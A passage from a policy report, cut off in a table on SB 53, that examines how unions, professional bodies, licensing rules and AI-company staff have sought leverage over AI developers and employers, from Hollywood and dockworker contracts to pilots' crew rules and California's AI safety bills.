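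By the 2026 negotiations, a synthetic performer called Tilly Norwood had attracted a lot of publicity. Many people expected the union to demand a "Tilly tax", which would require a producer using such a character to pay into a fund what a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it, because they were not yet using synthetic performers and did not want rules for a hypothetical case.

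The union settled for a procedure that applies when producers want to use a synthetic performer in a human role. Producers say they do not intend to do this unless the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a digital replica. They must notify the union and negotiate, and an arbitrator can award damages greater than what a human actor would have earned. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so its strength will depend on how the first few arbitrators interpret the phrase. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. Delaying a shoot that long could deter producers more than the damages would.

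Another new clause matters more for AI researchers. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), producers may not use an actor's replica during a strike if they would need consent for it and the actor could refuse to work. In the bargaining model, this stops r, the share of work that continues without the strikers, from rising as replicas improve. An AI developer could make an equivalent promise not to give strikers' work to AI agents. Researchers would probably have to win this promise soon, because the developer would give up more by making it as its agents get better.

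The actors did not strike in 2026 either. Their contract also runs for four years, with raises of 3% a year, whereas the 2023 contract began with 7%. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports turnout of only 19%, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of what most members thought of the AI terms.

Advertisers had already accepted a stricter rule in SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, which the union says bars companies from using performers' data to train AI without consent. The film and television contract only entitles the union to notice of training licences, in almost the same words as the writers' clause.

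### OpenAI's agreement over Sora 2

Actors have also obtained a commitment directly from an AI developer. When OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 in autumn 2025, its policy required performers to opt in before users could copy their voice or likeness. Users still generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who reported this to SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, talent agencies and OpenAI announced that they would work together on better safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

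This counts as a safety constraint, since OpenAI agreed to restrict what its model would produce to prevent harm. But the union's members do not work for OpenAI, so it did not win the restriction by bargaining as the workers' representative or by threatening a strike. Martin Luther King Jr.'s family had obtained a similar promise four days earlier without a union. Famous people can attract bad publicity for a developer and may be able to sue it, and that seems to have been enough to obtain both promises.

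People who are not famous have less leverage over OpenAI. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Fortune (2025) that such agreements were "all well and good if you're famous". Screenwriters cannot withhold their scripts from a developer as actors can withhold their faces, because the studios own the scripts.

### East-coast dockworkers

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union that boycotted Soviet cargo in 1980, represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. On 1 October 2024 it began its first coast-wide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) puts the number of strikers at 45,000. The strike caused cargo backlogs at 36 ports and a surge in shipping prices, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.

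The strike ended after three days, when employers offered a 62% raise over six years that would take top pay from $39 to $63 an hour. The two sides gave themselves until 15 January to settle the dispute over automation, with a second strike likely if they failed. They reached an agreement a week before the deadline.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) contract gives employers more freedom to introduce new technology, including semi-automated cranes, but they have to hire new workers when they do. Full automation remains prohibited until the contract expires in September 2030. The ILA's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation". The Maritime Executive notes that he gave no details, and that the union had earlier insisted it would not accept even semi-automation.

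The union therefore gave up its most ambitious demand. The previous contract, from 2018, already barred fully automated terminals, and the USMX (2025) settlement keeps that contract's terms in force. The union's main gain on automation was the link to hiring, which FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* describes as job guarantees tied to semi-automated equipment. If each new machine brings new jobs, employers save less by installing it. Almost 99% of the members who voted approved the deal.

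The employers conceded a very large raise after three days but took three more months to settle automation. They seem to have cared more about controlling technology than about wages, at least for a raise of that size. AI developers may feel the same. They already pay researchers extremely well, so money would be the easiest thing for them to give a union.

The dockworkers benefited from decisions by both the president and the president-elect. President Biden declined to use a law that lets the government seek a court order suspending a strike for 80 days. In December, during the talks on automation, President-elect Trump publicly sided with the union, saying that automation saved too little money to justify the harm to workers. AI researchers who opposed a Pentagon contract could not expect such help, because the government would be the customer.

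### Newsrooms, casinos and a games studio

Many recent contracts give unions notice of new AI systems and a chance to negotiate over them. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. At Politico, managers introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The journalists took the company to arbitration, and managers dismantled the tools.

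The Politico case shows that a union willing to enforce a notice clause can get rid of a system that makes errors, which protects readers as well as staff. But the contract bound only the publisher, so the developers whose models it used could keep selling them elsewhere.

In Las Vegas, the Culinary Workers Union has made casinos give staff advance notice of new technology. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) cites observers who think unions win such limits more easily where they represent a large share of an industry's workers, as they do in casinos. It also reports that employers want contract language in return that confirms management's right to use AI. Employers still have to give notice and discuss the effects, but they decide whether to use the technology.

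One agreement of this kind is with a company that also develops AI, Microsoft. It owns the video-game company ZeniMax, where the Communications Workers of America represents hundreds of staff. The union leader Christy Hoffman, in *Why empowered workers are vital for reaping the full benefits of AI*, says that Microsoft must inform the union whenever AI or automation "may impact work performed" by its members, and negotiate if asked. The agreement limits how Microsoft uses AI at ZeniMax but does not affect how it trains its models or who it sells them to.

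### When bargaining over AI works

Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) compared how workers in Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa tried to influence AI in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a study for the International Labour Organization. This UN agency uses "social dialogue" to mean anything from formal bargaining to an exchange of information. They found that the workers' efforts were more effective where employers could not easily escape their workforce, where workers had support for a collective voice, and where unions included people in weaker positions.

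Escape, which the researchers call "employer exit", is the reverse of Hirschman's exit because the employer leaves the workers, for example by outsourcing their jobs or replacing skilled staff with machines. Laws, contracts and scarce skills can make this harder. Escape is hard at East-coast ports because ships have to unload somewhere and the same union represents dockworkers along the whole coast. Google could more easily escape a recognised union in London by moving work on its Gemini models to California.

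The point about weaker workers is also relevant to AI developers, because the raters, guards and researchers who work for one developer may have different employers. A union for researchers alone would be easier to organise, but the developer could still move some tasks to contractors.

The study draws on interviews, documents and news reports, which are better suited to explaining how particular agreements came about than to measuring how much each condition matters. Success in the study means that AI improves work, for example by adding to people's skills instead of replacing them. A developer could meet that standard and still release a model that endangers the public.

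### Partnerships with developers

Some unions cooperate with developers. In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would share information about AI with unions and consider workers' views when designing products, and the two would jointly propose policies on skills. Microsoft also extended its promise to stay neutral when workers try to form a union.

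The AFL-CIO gained information and an easier path to new members. Microsoft gained workers' advice on its products and presumably some goodwill from organisations that might otherwise oppose it. The announcement set no limits on what Microsoft could train, release or sell.

Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership* points out that the two sides published little beyond a press release, and that their partnership does not appear to be a binding contract. If Microsoft ignored their advice, the unions might have no remedy. It was also unclear whether OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, would take part. The ZeniMax agreement is much narrower, but the union can enforce it.

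The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) also accepted money. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to teach 400,000 teachers about AI over five years. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million in cash and technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 for the first year. The deal gave the union training that few schools could afford and gave the companies contact with teachers for less than $60 each. Teachers influence what schools buy and what pupils learn to use.

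The courses cover safety and privacy, which may prevent some harm in classrooms. But the companies did not announce any safety constraint they had accepted in exchange for the union's cooperation.

Critics argue that such funding will make a union hesitate to criticize companies that pay for one of its main projects. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, has replied that the union approached the companies because nobody else was offering to help, and that teachers design and lead the courses. The union also owns the material.

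Control over the courses does more to address the worry that they will be advertisements than the worry about the union's independence. The money had not stopped Weingarten from wanting regulation by April 2026, when she complained to Bloomberg Government that without a law, unions had to fight over AI "contract by contract, court by court". A better test of the union's independence would be how the AFT responded if one of its three funders opposed a particular rule that would protect pupils, though silence would be hard to interpret because the union might have other priorities.

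### Raters and data labellers

Developers rely on large numbers of people to label training data, write example answers and rate model outputs. Many of these workers see a model's mistakes before anyone outside the company does, so they can have first-hand knowledge of safety problems.

Contract workers on AI products can rarely put pressure on the developer. In 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's Bard chatbot for the contractor Appen, warned members of Congress that raters had too little time to check answers properly and that the product could become dangerous. Appen dismissed him and five colleagues within weeks, citing business conditions. In 2025 GlobalLogic, another contractor, laid off more than 200 people who had worked on Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions.

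A developer can replace a contractor, move the work to another country or have an AI model do some of the rating. Doellgast and colleagues describe global supplier networks where workers are often poorly paid and large technology companies hold most of the power. In Nairobi in May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI through contractors voted to create a union. Even a recognised union there would normally have to negotiate with the contractor first, and the contractor cannot decide how carefully OpenAI tests a model.

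Some labellers are doctors, lawyers or mathematicians, who would be harder for developers to replace. But many of them do this work part-time through online platforms and never meet one another. Labellers would probably gain more from an alliance with a developer's own researchers, who could insist on enough time for safety checks and confirm a labeller's warning.

### Security guards

On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 security officers in California authorised a strike. They guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Salesforce but work for agencies such as Allied Universal and Securitas. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that the officers' union had spent about five months negotiating for higher wages, better healthcare and more training.

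The previous week, Anthropic had told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after Allied warned of a strike by guards. The union said it had neither authorised nor threatened a strike on those days. The warning emptied a frontier developer's office, which no petition by researchers had done, but it probably did not stop much research because most staff could keep working on their laptops.

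A long strike could be more serious, because AI companies have valuable models and equipment to protect and have received threats against their staff. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in April. But the guards' dispute is with the agencies that employ them, and those agencies can send replacements, at least for a while. The union called this a strike against violations of labour law, and if that is correct, the agencies cannot make the replacements permanent.

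None of the guards' demands would restrict an AI model. The guards could in theory refuse to protect a company that broke a safety promise, but that would be close to the kind of secondary boycott that US law prohibits. Guards and researchers would also find it difficult to bargain together, because US law bars the National Labor Relations Board from putting guards in the same bargaining unit as other employees.

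### Construction unions

Electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers build the data centres where developers train their models. They have considerable leverage, since a company cannot use chips without a building and electricity, and experienced electricians are scarce. But the AI boom gives them well-paid work, so they have little reason to slow it down.

Some safety constraints threaten data centre construction more than others. Testing a model before release does not reduce the need for data centres, and may require more computing power. A long pause in training, or a cap on the computing power used for it, could lead companies to cancel projects. Construction unions might therefore accept testing but oppose a pause or cap, even if their members were worried about AI.

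Data centre construction can divide the labour movement. The AFL-CIO includes construction unions as well as actors, teachers and communications workers, whose jobs AI may threaten. When the Trump administration proposed faster permits for data centres in March 2026, some union leaders criticised the idea as harmful to workers, according to Bloomberg Government. Construction workers who need the building work could easily disagree.

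### How AI researchers compare

Writers and dockworkers have leverage because their unions represent nearly everyone who does the work for the main employers, so a studio or port cannot easily find experienced replacements during a strike. Scarce skills are not the main source of strength for most of these unions. Many people would like to write for television, and an employer could train a crane operator much faster than a senior AI researcher.

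AI researchers, by contrast, are individually very hard to replace, but no frontier developer recognises a union for them, so a developer can hope that many will keep working during a dispute.

The two groups' demands also differ. Writers, actors and dockworkers went on strike mainly to protect their own pay and jobs, and none of these unions has used a strike to win a limit that mostly benefits other people, as outside testing of AI models would. The table compares the two groups, and its judgements about how easily each can be replaced are approximate.

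| Group | How easily employers can replace them | Union coverage | Who bears the cost of a stoppage | What they have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV writers | Individually easy, collectively hard | Nearly all work for major studios | Studios, writers and other film crews | Limits on AI in writing; notice of training licences |
| Film and TV actors | Hard for stars, easier for others | Nearly all work for major studios | Studios, actors and other film crews | Consent and pay for replicas; no replicas of strikers |
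| East-coast dockworkers | Hard at short notice | Nearly all container work | Ports, importers and consumers | No full automation; new jobs with new machines |
| Newsroom staff | Moderately easy | Varies by publisher | Publishers and readers | Notice and bargaining; Politico withdrew AI tools |
| Las Vegas casino workers | Individually easy, collectively hard | High | Casinos, hotels and guests | Advance notice of new technology |
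| Raters and data labellers | Easy for most | Very low | Contractors first, then developers | Little on safety |
| Security guards at AI offices | Fairly easy | High among the agencies' guards in this dispute | Agencies first, then their clients | No AI limits sought |
| Data-centre builders | Hard for skilled trades | Varies by region and project | Builders and developers | Jobs; no AI limits sought |
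| AI researchers | Very hard for senior staff, for now | No recognised union at a frontier developer | Developers and their investors | Google's exit from Maven; fewer limits on criticism after leaving |

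## Professional associations, codes and licences

If the law allows only members of a profession to do its work, the profession can gain leverage over employers similar to that of the writers' and dockworkers' unions.

Professions have up to three powers: to state what members owe the public, to discipline or expel those who break the rules, and to control who may practise. Medicine and law have all three, although a public board or court, not the association, usually issues the licence. Computing associations can state duties but have weak powers of discipline and almost no control over who may practise.

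### What the ACM code requires

The ACM's code of ethics (2018) treats the public good as the most important consideration. It requires members to take "extraordinary care" with machine-learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must either keep reassessing it or not deploy it. This condition applies to every frontier model, but a developer that tests its models often after release could claim to comply, so the duty is closer to a requirement for continuous testing than to a ban.

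Members must also report signs of risk, and may have to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. They should keep an employer's secrets unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code. Even then, they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities. A researcher who gave a regulator evidence of careless testing could therefore cite the code in her defence more easily than one who gave the same evidence to a journalist.

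Members' own ethical judgement "should be the final guide" when they decide whether to accept an assignment. This is close to the right to refuse that Google DeepMind's staff want, but the provision binds the employee and not Google.

The code does not settle disputes over military customers. Under the code, the people responsible for a system that is meant to cause harm must make sure the harm is ethically justified. A researcher who resigns over a Pentagon contract and a manager who signs it out of concern for national defence could both believe they are following this rule.

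Enforcement is weak. Under the ACM's 2022 procedures, its chief executive and the chair of its ethics committee may decline any complaint, for example because another organisation has a greater interest in the dispute. An employer often would. If a case reaches a full hearing, three-quarters of the ACM's governing council must agree before a sanction takes effect. Sanctions on a member include a letter of admonishment, a ban from ACM conferences or publications, and expulsion. A publication ban would do little harm to a researcher whose employer keeps most of their work secret.

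### Whether the code changes decisions

Even without sanctions, a code might influence people by reminding them of their duties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected a test. The researchers told about half the participants that their fictional employer had strong ethical standards. They told the others that its culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

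The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for either students or professionals. However, in the situation about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of those who did not. The study had only about 50 professionals in each group, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The effect at work could be even smaller, because an employee who follows the code may lose their job, whereas participants risked nothing by giving an ethical answer.

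Real scandals may be more persuasive than codes. McNamara and colleagues found that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would agree to write software to cheat a test, while students who did not mention it were more willing. The students who mentioned the scandal may already have cared more about ethics.

A code could also help an employee in court. Grace Pierce, a doctor who had opposed further work on a drug containing saccharin, sued Ortho Pharmaceutical for wrongful dismissal. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes express public policy, and that a company may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate that policy. She still lost, because the court thought she and her employer merely had different medical opinions. An AI researcher who thought a model needed more testing might well lose for the same reason.

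### The end of the software licensing exam

US states license engineers using exams set by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). NCEES introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and ended it after the April 2019 sitting. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings.

According to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (National Society of Professional Engineers, 2018), 15 first-time candidates took the software engineering exam in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran the exams, said the numbers were low because few software graduates took the general engineering exam that came first, and because state boards were not regulating software engineering, so people had little reason to seek a licence. IEEE-USA, which represents American members of an international engineering association, added that many competent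 software engineers lacked the background for the general exam.

The lack of regulation was probably the more important reason. People will study for an exam outside their field if they must pass it to work. Texas had licensed software engineers since 1998, but most employers never needed to hire a licensed one.

Computing professionals were divided over licensing. The ACM opposed it in 1999, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable, but the engineering society and the IEEE Computer Society helped to develop the software engineering exam. Software engineers can still get a licence through the computer engineering exam, but hardly any AI developer would require one.

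### How a licence becomes a veto

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal the plans for many buildings and bridges, and is personally responsible for those plans. In 1981 two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the design.

An engineer who thinks a design is unsafe can refuse to seal it, and the client cannot lawfully build it until another licensed engineer agrees to seal it. Until then, r, the share of work that continues in the bargaining model, is zero for that project. The client may have trouble finding a replacement, because anyone who approved a dangerous design would risk their own licence. The veto depends on both the licence and a law requiring a licensed person's approval, so an AI researcher with a licence but no required signature would be as easy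 to overrule as before.

Most US states do not require a licence for engineers who work on their own company's products. Many also exempted gas companies until overpressurised pipes caused explosions and fires in Massachusetts in September 2018, killing one person. No licensed engineer had reviewed the plans for the pipe work that led to the accident, and Massachusetts began to require such a review within months. Licensing engineers would change little at a frontier developer unless lawmakers also removed the exemption for AI companies.

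Doctors have obstructed a state government by refusing to take part in an execution. In February 2006, a federal judge allowed California to execute Michael Morales only if medical professionals took part to reduce the risk of pain. Two anaesthetists withdrew shortly before the execution, and the state could not find a licensed professional willing to carry out the alternative the judge had allowed. California has not executed anyone since, partly because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium.

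A government can override a profession's refusal to take part in its work. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took an active part in executions. Two years later the state's Supreme Court ruled that the board had no power to do so, because state law required a doctor to be present. AI researchers who wanted a professional veto over military work would have a similar problem, since the government that issued their licences would also be the customer.

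### Pilots and the two-person cockpit

Airline pilots are a closer comparison for people whose work AI may automate. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. *European Regulators Prepare for Reduced Crew Operations* (2024), published by the North American pilots' union ALPA, describes how the union joined European and international pilots' associations in early 2023 to oppose the change.

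The pilots' position gained support in 2025, when EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, research could not sufficiently demonstrate that the proposal was as safe as having two pilots on duty.

The research behind this conclusion included interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, explain that a pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. Equipment is less reliable than a colleague in the next seat at detecting that the pilot in control has fallen ill. A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned.

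Rutten and colleagues did not show that the proposal would cause more accidents. The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, and one of the experiments had few participants. The finding still favoured the pilots because the proposal had to be shown to be at least as safe as existing practice. AI developers do not generally have to prove that a new model is as safe as the one it replaces, so staff who object to a release usually have to argue that it is dangerous.

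It is unclear how much the pilots' campaign influenced the agency. Airport Technology's *EASA suspends single pilot operations* mentions union opposition, but EASA itself cites safety and technology. In January 2025, before the final report, the agency had already shifted its plans towards better cockpits for two pilots. Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor* notes that the agency had also recently replaced a long-serving director who openly supported single-pilot flying.

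The pilots' victory is not final. EASA could still allow smaller crews if new technology proves beneficial, and ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warned of continued pressure for smaller crews. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, has since cited the European research in a paper to the United Nations aviation agency.

A licence can also give its holder only limited protection. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* reports that 69.1% of 7,200 pilots surveyed in August and September 2026 worried about negative consequences if they refused to work beyond their normal duty period. Nearly a quarter said they flew when unfit without reporting it. A pilots' association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, but the results suggest that a legal power to refuse does not remove the fear of what an employer might do.

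| Occupation | Who controls entry | Where the law requires them | What limits their veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Nobody | Almost nowhere | The employer can assign someone else |
| US licensed engineers | State boards | Plans for many buildings and public works | Exemptions for most company products |
| US doctors | State medical boards | Surgery, most prescriptions and other treatment | Another doctor may agree; the state may override the profession |
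| Airline pilots | Aviation authorities | Every airline flight, usually two pilots | Fear of discipline; regulators can change crew rules |

### Protecting the public and protecting incomes

AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* says that pilots' unions see smaller crews as a threat to both safety and jobs. The unions' two motives are hard to separate because a rule requiring two pilots protects passengers and also keeps more pilots employed.

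Licensing also tends to raise pay by limiting the number of people who can do a job. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed US workers earned about 18% more than similar workers without a licence. Some of that difference may reflect skills their data did not measure. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing improved quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined.

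People with a financial interest in a safety rule can still be right about it, but their interest is a reason to want independent evidence, like the European cockpit research. AI researchers would also be suspected of protecting their jobs if they asked for a rule requiring a human researcher to approve each new model. They are paid so well that the public would probably have little sympathy for protecting those jobs.

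### Rules for doctors and lawyers who use AI

Professions can also influence developers through what their members buy. If a medical or legal body tells its members not to use a product unless it meets certain conditions, the developer has to meet them or lose those sales. Unions in film and the ports restrict deployers through contracts, while a professional rule can apply to everyone in an occupation, including the self-employed.

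The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' association, advised in July 2024 that lawyers generally need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs. It said that standard wording in a client contract is not enough. This makes tools that do not train on lawyers' inputs easier to sell to law firms. The Association cannot discipline lawyers, but state authorities often take its advice into account.

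In June 2025 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that AI tools used in patient care should be able to explain their outputs in a form doctors can act on. It wants a regulator or medical society, not the developer, to decide whether a tool does so, and it does not accept trade secrets as a sufficient excuse. This could push developers towards models that outsiders can examine, which many AI safety researchers also want. But following the policy is not a condition of a medical licence, so a hospital can still buy a tool that does not meet it.

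A body that controls licences can set firmer conditions. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The system may not suggest case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces. Garfield deploys a model developed by a supplier, and that model has to work within these limits.

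These rules often make the professional responsible for a developer's mistakes. In June 2025 the High Court in London criticised a solicitor who had relied on legal research his client did using AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator and said that guidance alone was not enough to prevent such misuse. The developer faced no penalty. Developers will still lose business if lawyers become afraid to use their products, but that is a slower and less certain incentive than a fine.

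Professional rules on AI are strongest where a mistake harms a client or patient. A doctors' association has little reason to consider whether the company that makes a reliable diagnostic tool also sells to the Pentagon or trains models it could lose control of.

### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers have sometimes acted together as a profession without a licence or an association. In February 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, a leading arms company. In April the Australian researcher Toby Walsh organised a letter in which about 50 researchers threatened a boycott. Belfield notes that the boycott covered the whole university, not just the new centre. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful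 human control.

The president, Shin Sung-chul, gave that assurance almost immediately, and the researchers ended the boycott within a week. KAIST kept the centre open and continued to work with its partner.

KAIST said it had never intended to build such weapons, so K, what it had to give up by conceding in the bargaining model, was close to zero. It stood to lose more from the boycott, since a university needs foreign collaborators for joint research and for its reputation. The case is good evidence that researchers can coordinate across nearly 30 countries, but weaker evidence that they can stop a project an institution really wants. Nobody outside KAIST gained a right to inspect the centre's work.

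A similar boycott would do less harm to a frontier developer, which depends much less on visiting academics. Outside researchers could refuse to take jobs there or to help test its models. Refusing to test them might make the models less safe, so refusing jobs seems the better choice for people who worry about catastrophic accidents.

### Ethics review at conferences

Conferences have influence over researchers because many want to publish their work there. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began to require authors to include a statement on their work's possible effects on society. Technical reviewers could also send a paper to ethics reviewers, who examined 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. The organisers rejected four of these because of ethical concerns and accepted seven on condition that the authors dealt with the problems. The next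 year they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

Some authors may have changed or withheld a project because they knew they would have to defend it, so the review may have been useful despite the small numbers. But it comes after most of the research is finished, and a rejected author can still put the paper online. Reviewers also tend to consider matters such as consent and biased data, which they can judge from the paper itself. It is much harder to judge from a paper whether a company should sell a model to an army.

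Conference review matters less as developers publish less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. If reviewers made ethics rules much stricter, companies could respond by submitting even less, and outsiders would then know less about the most capable models.

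Researchers who care about their academic reputation may still pressure an employer to publish. That gives conferences some influence over recruitment, but none over whether a model is released.

### Whether to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write technical standards and discipline its members. She wants to move some control over design from companies to engineers. BCS, the British professional body for computing, recommended in 2024 that people in high-stakes AI roles should be registered professionals. BCS already registers computing professionals, so it would probably gain members and income if this were required.

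These proposals to license engineers differ from licensing AI models or companies, which Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate in 2023. An engineer's licence can give employees power over their employer, whereas a company's licence gives that power to the government.

One objection to licensing is that nobody knows what the exam should test. Structural engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand and have learned from centuries of failures, but AI researchers do not agree on how to show that a frontier model is safe. An exam written in 2024 might have been badly out of date by 2026, and a licence could then give the public false confidence. The objection applies less to duties such as recording test results honestly and reporting dangerous incidents, which do not require a complete theory of safe AI.

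A broad licence would also cover very many people, most of whom do nothing dangerous. It could keep out capable researchers who are self-taught or trained abroad, and large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Governments also worry about losing technology businesses. Alberta's law reserved the title "engineer" for licensed people, but when the professional regulator tried to stop a software company from using "software engineer", a court ruled against it in 2023. The province then changed its law to let people use that title without a licence.

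A narrower rule would avoid much of this. Ordinary programmers would need no licence, but a developer could not release a frontier model until a licensed safety engineer had approved the test results. An engineer who knowingly approved inadequate tests would lose their licence. Judging by the pilots' survey, the law would also have to protect engineers from being fired for refusing approval.

A legal requirement for a human's signature could preserve some of researchers' leverage after AI has made them easier to replace. An employer could use AI agents to run a striker's experiments, but not to provide the signature. The two-pilot rule protects pilots in much the same way, because an airline cannot remove one from the cockpit just because autopilots have improved.

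Finding independent people to sign is a harder problem. Few people understand frontier models well enough, and many of them work for the developers or own shares in them. A company could keep looking until it found a licensed engineer who shared its managers' tolerance for risk. Safety researchers also disagree widely about how risky the models are, so two honest engineers could reach opposite decisions on the same model. The licensing body would need to set minimum tests and check the decisions itself, which would make it more like a regulator than a professional association.

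Opponents of military contracts would gain little from either kind of licence. Licensed engineers already design missiles and warships lawfully, and a safety engineer who checked that a military model worked as intended would be doing the job correctly.

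## Unions and AI staff in law-making

Workers who cannot persuade their own employer to accept a safety limit sometimes ask legislators to impose it on every employer. Developers often object to such limits because they say they would fall behind their rivals, and a law weakens this objection because their rivals must obey it too. The office of California state senator Scott Wiener made this argument for his 2025 bill SB 53, saying in a press release that the bill wrote developers' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

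A law can also protect the roughly nine in ten US workers who have no union. But to get one passed, unions and staff have to persuade legislators and a governor, whom the companies also lobby. A state law also does not put all developers under the same rules, because it does not bind those that do no business in the state.

### SB 1047 and its supporters

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

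Unions that backed the bill included the Service Employees International Union (SEIU, with nearly two million members), SAG-AFTRA, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the AFL-CIO's state body. Microsoft was among the companies that opposed the bill, so the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft evidently did not stop the state federation from supporting it.

Many of the developers' staff supported SB 1047 too. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta who had signed a statement in its favour. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives an earlier count of 113 signatories, of whom 37 then worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

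OpenAI argued that safety rules should come from the federal government and that California's AI safety bill could drive companies out of the state. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it", according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. Anthropic also had concerns, but Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in August that amendments had substantially improved the bill. The bill's whistleblower protections would have been awkward for companies to attack in public, and The Markup (2024) noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google had hardly mentioned them in their long letters to lawmakers.

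Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, had urged a veto.

SAG-AFTRA and the developers' staff both appealed on 9 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, so they could influence only Governor Newsom. The actors' union complained about fake nude images of its members, which a law on catastrophic risk would have done little to prevent. That month, Newsom went to the union's headquarters to sign two other bills it wanted, on digital replicas of performers. He could give the actors much of what they wanted without signing the safety bill.

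Legislators had heard from AI staff earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, opens with a passage from the "Right to Warn" letter, published two weeks earlier. But the state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before the letter came out, so the letter cannot explain that vote.

### How SB 53 changed

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but it does not set a standard that a model must meet. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a council of ironworkers among the bill's supporters as of 9 September 2025, alongside AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. None of the bill's three sponsors was a union.

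While the unions supported SB 53, legislators made it weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes the following changes to "opposition concerns":

| Provision | Earlier text | Text of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
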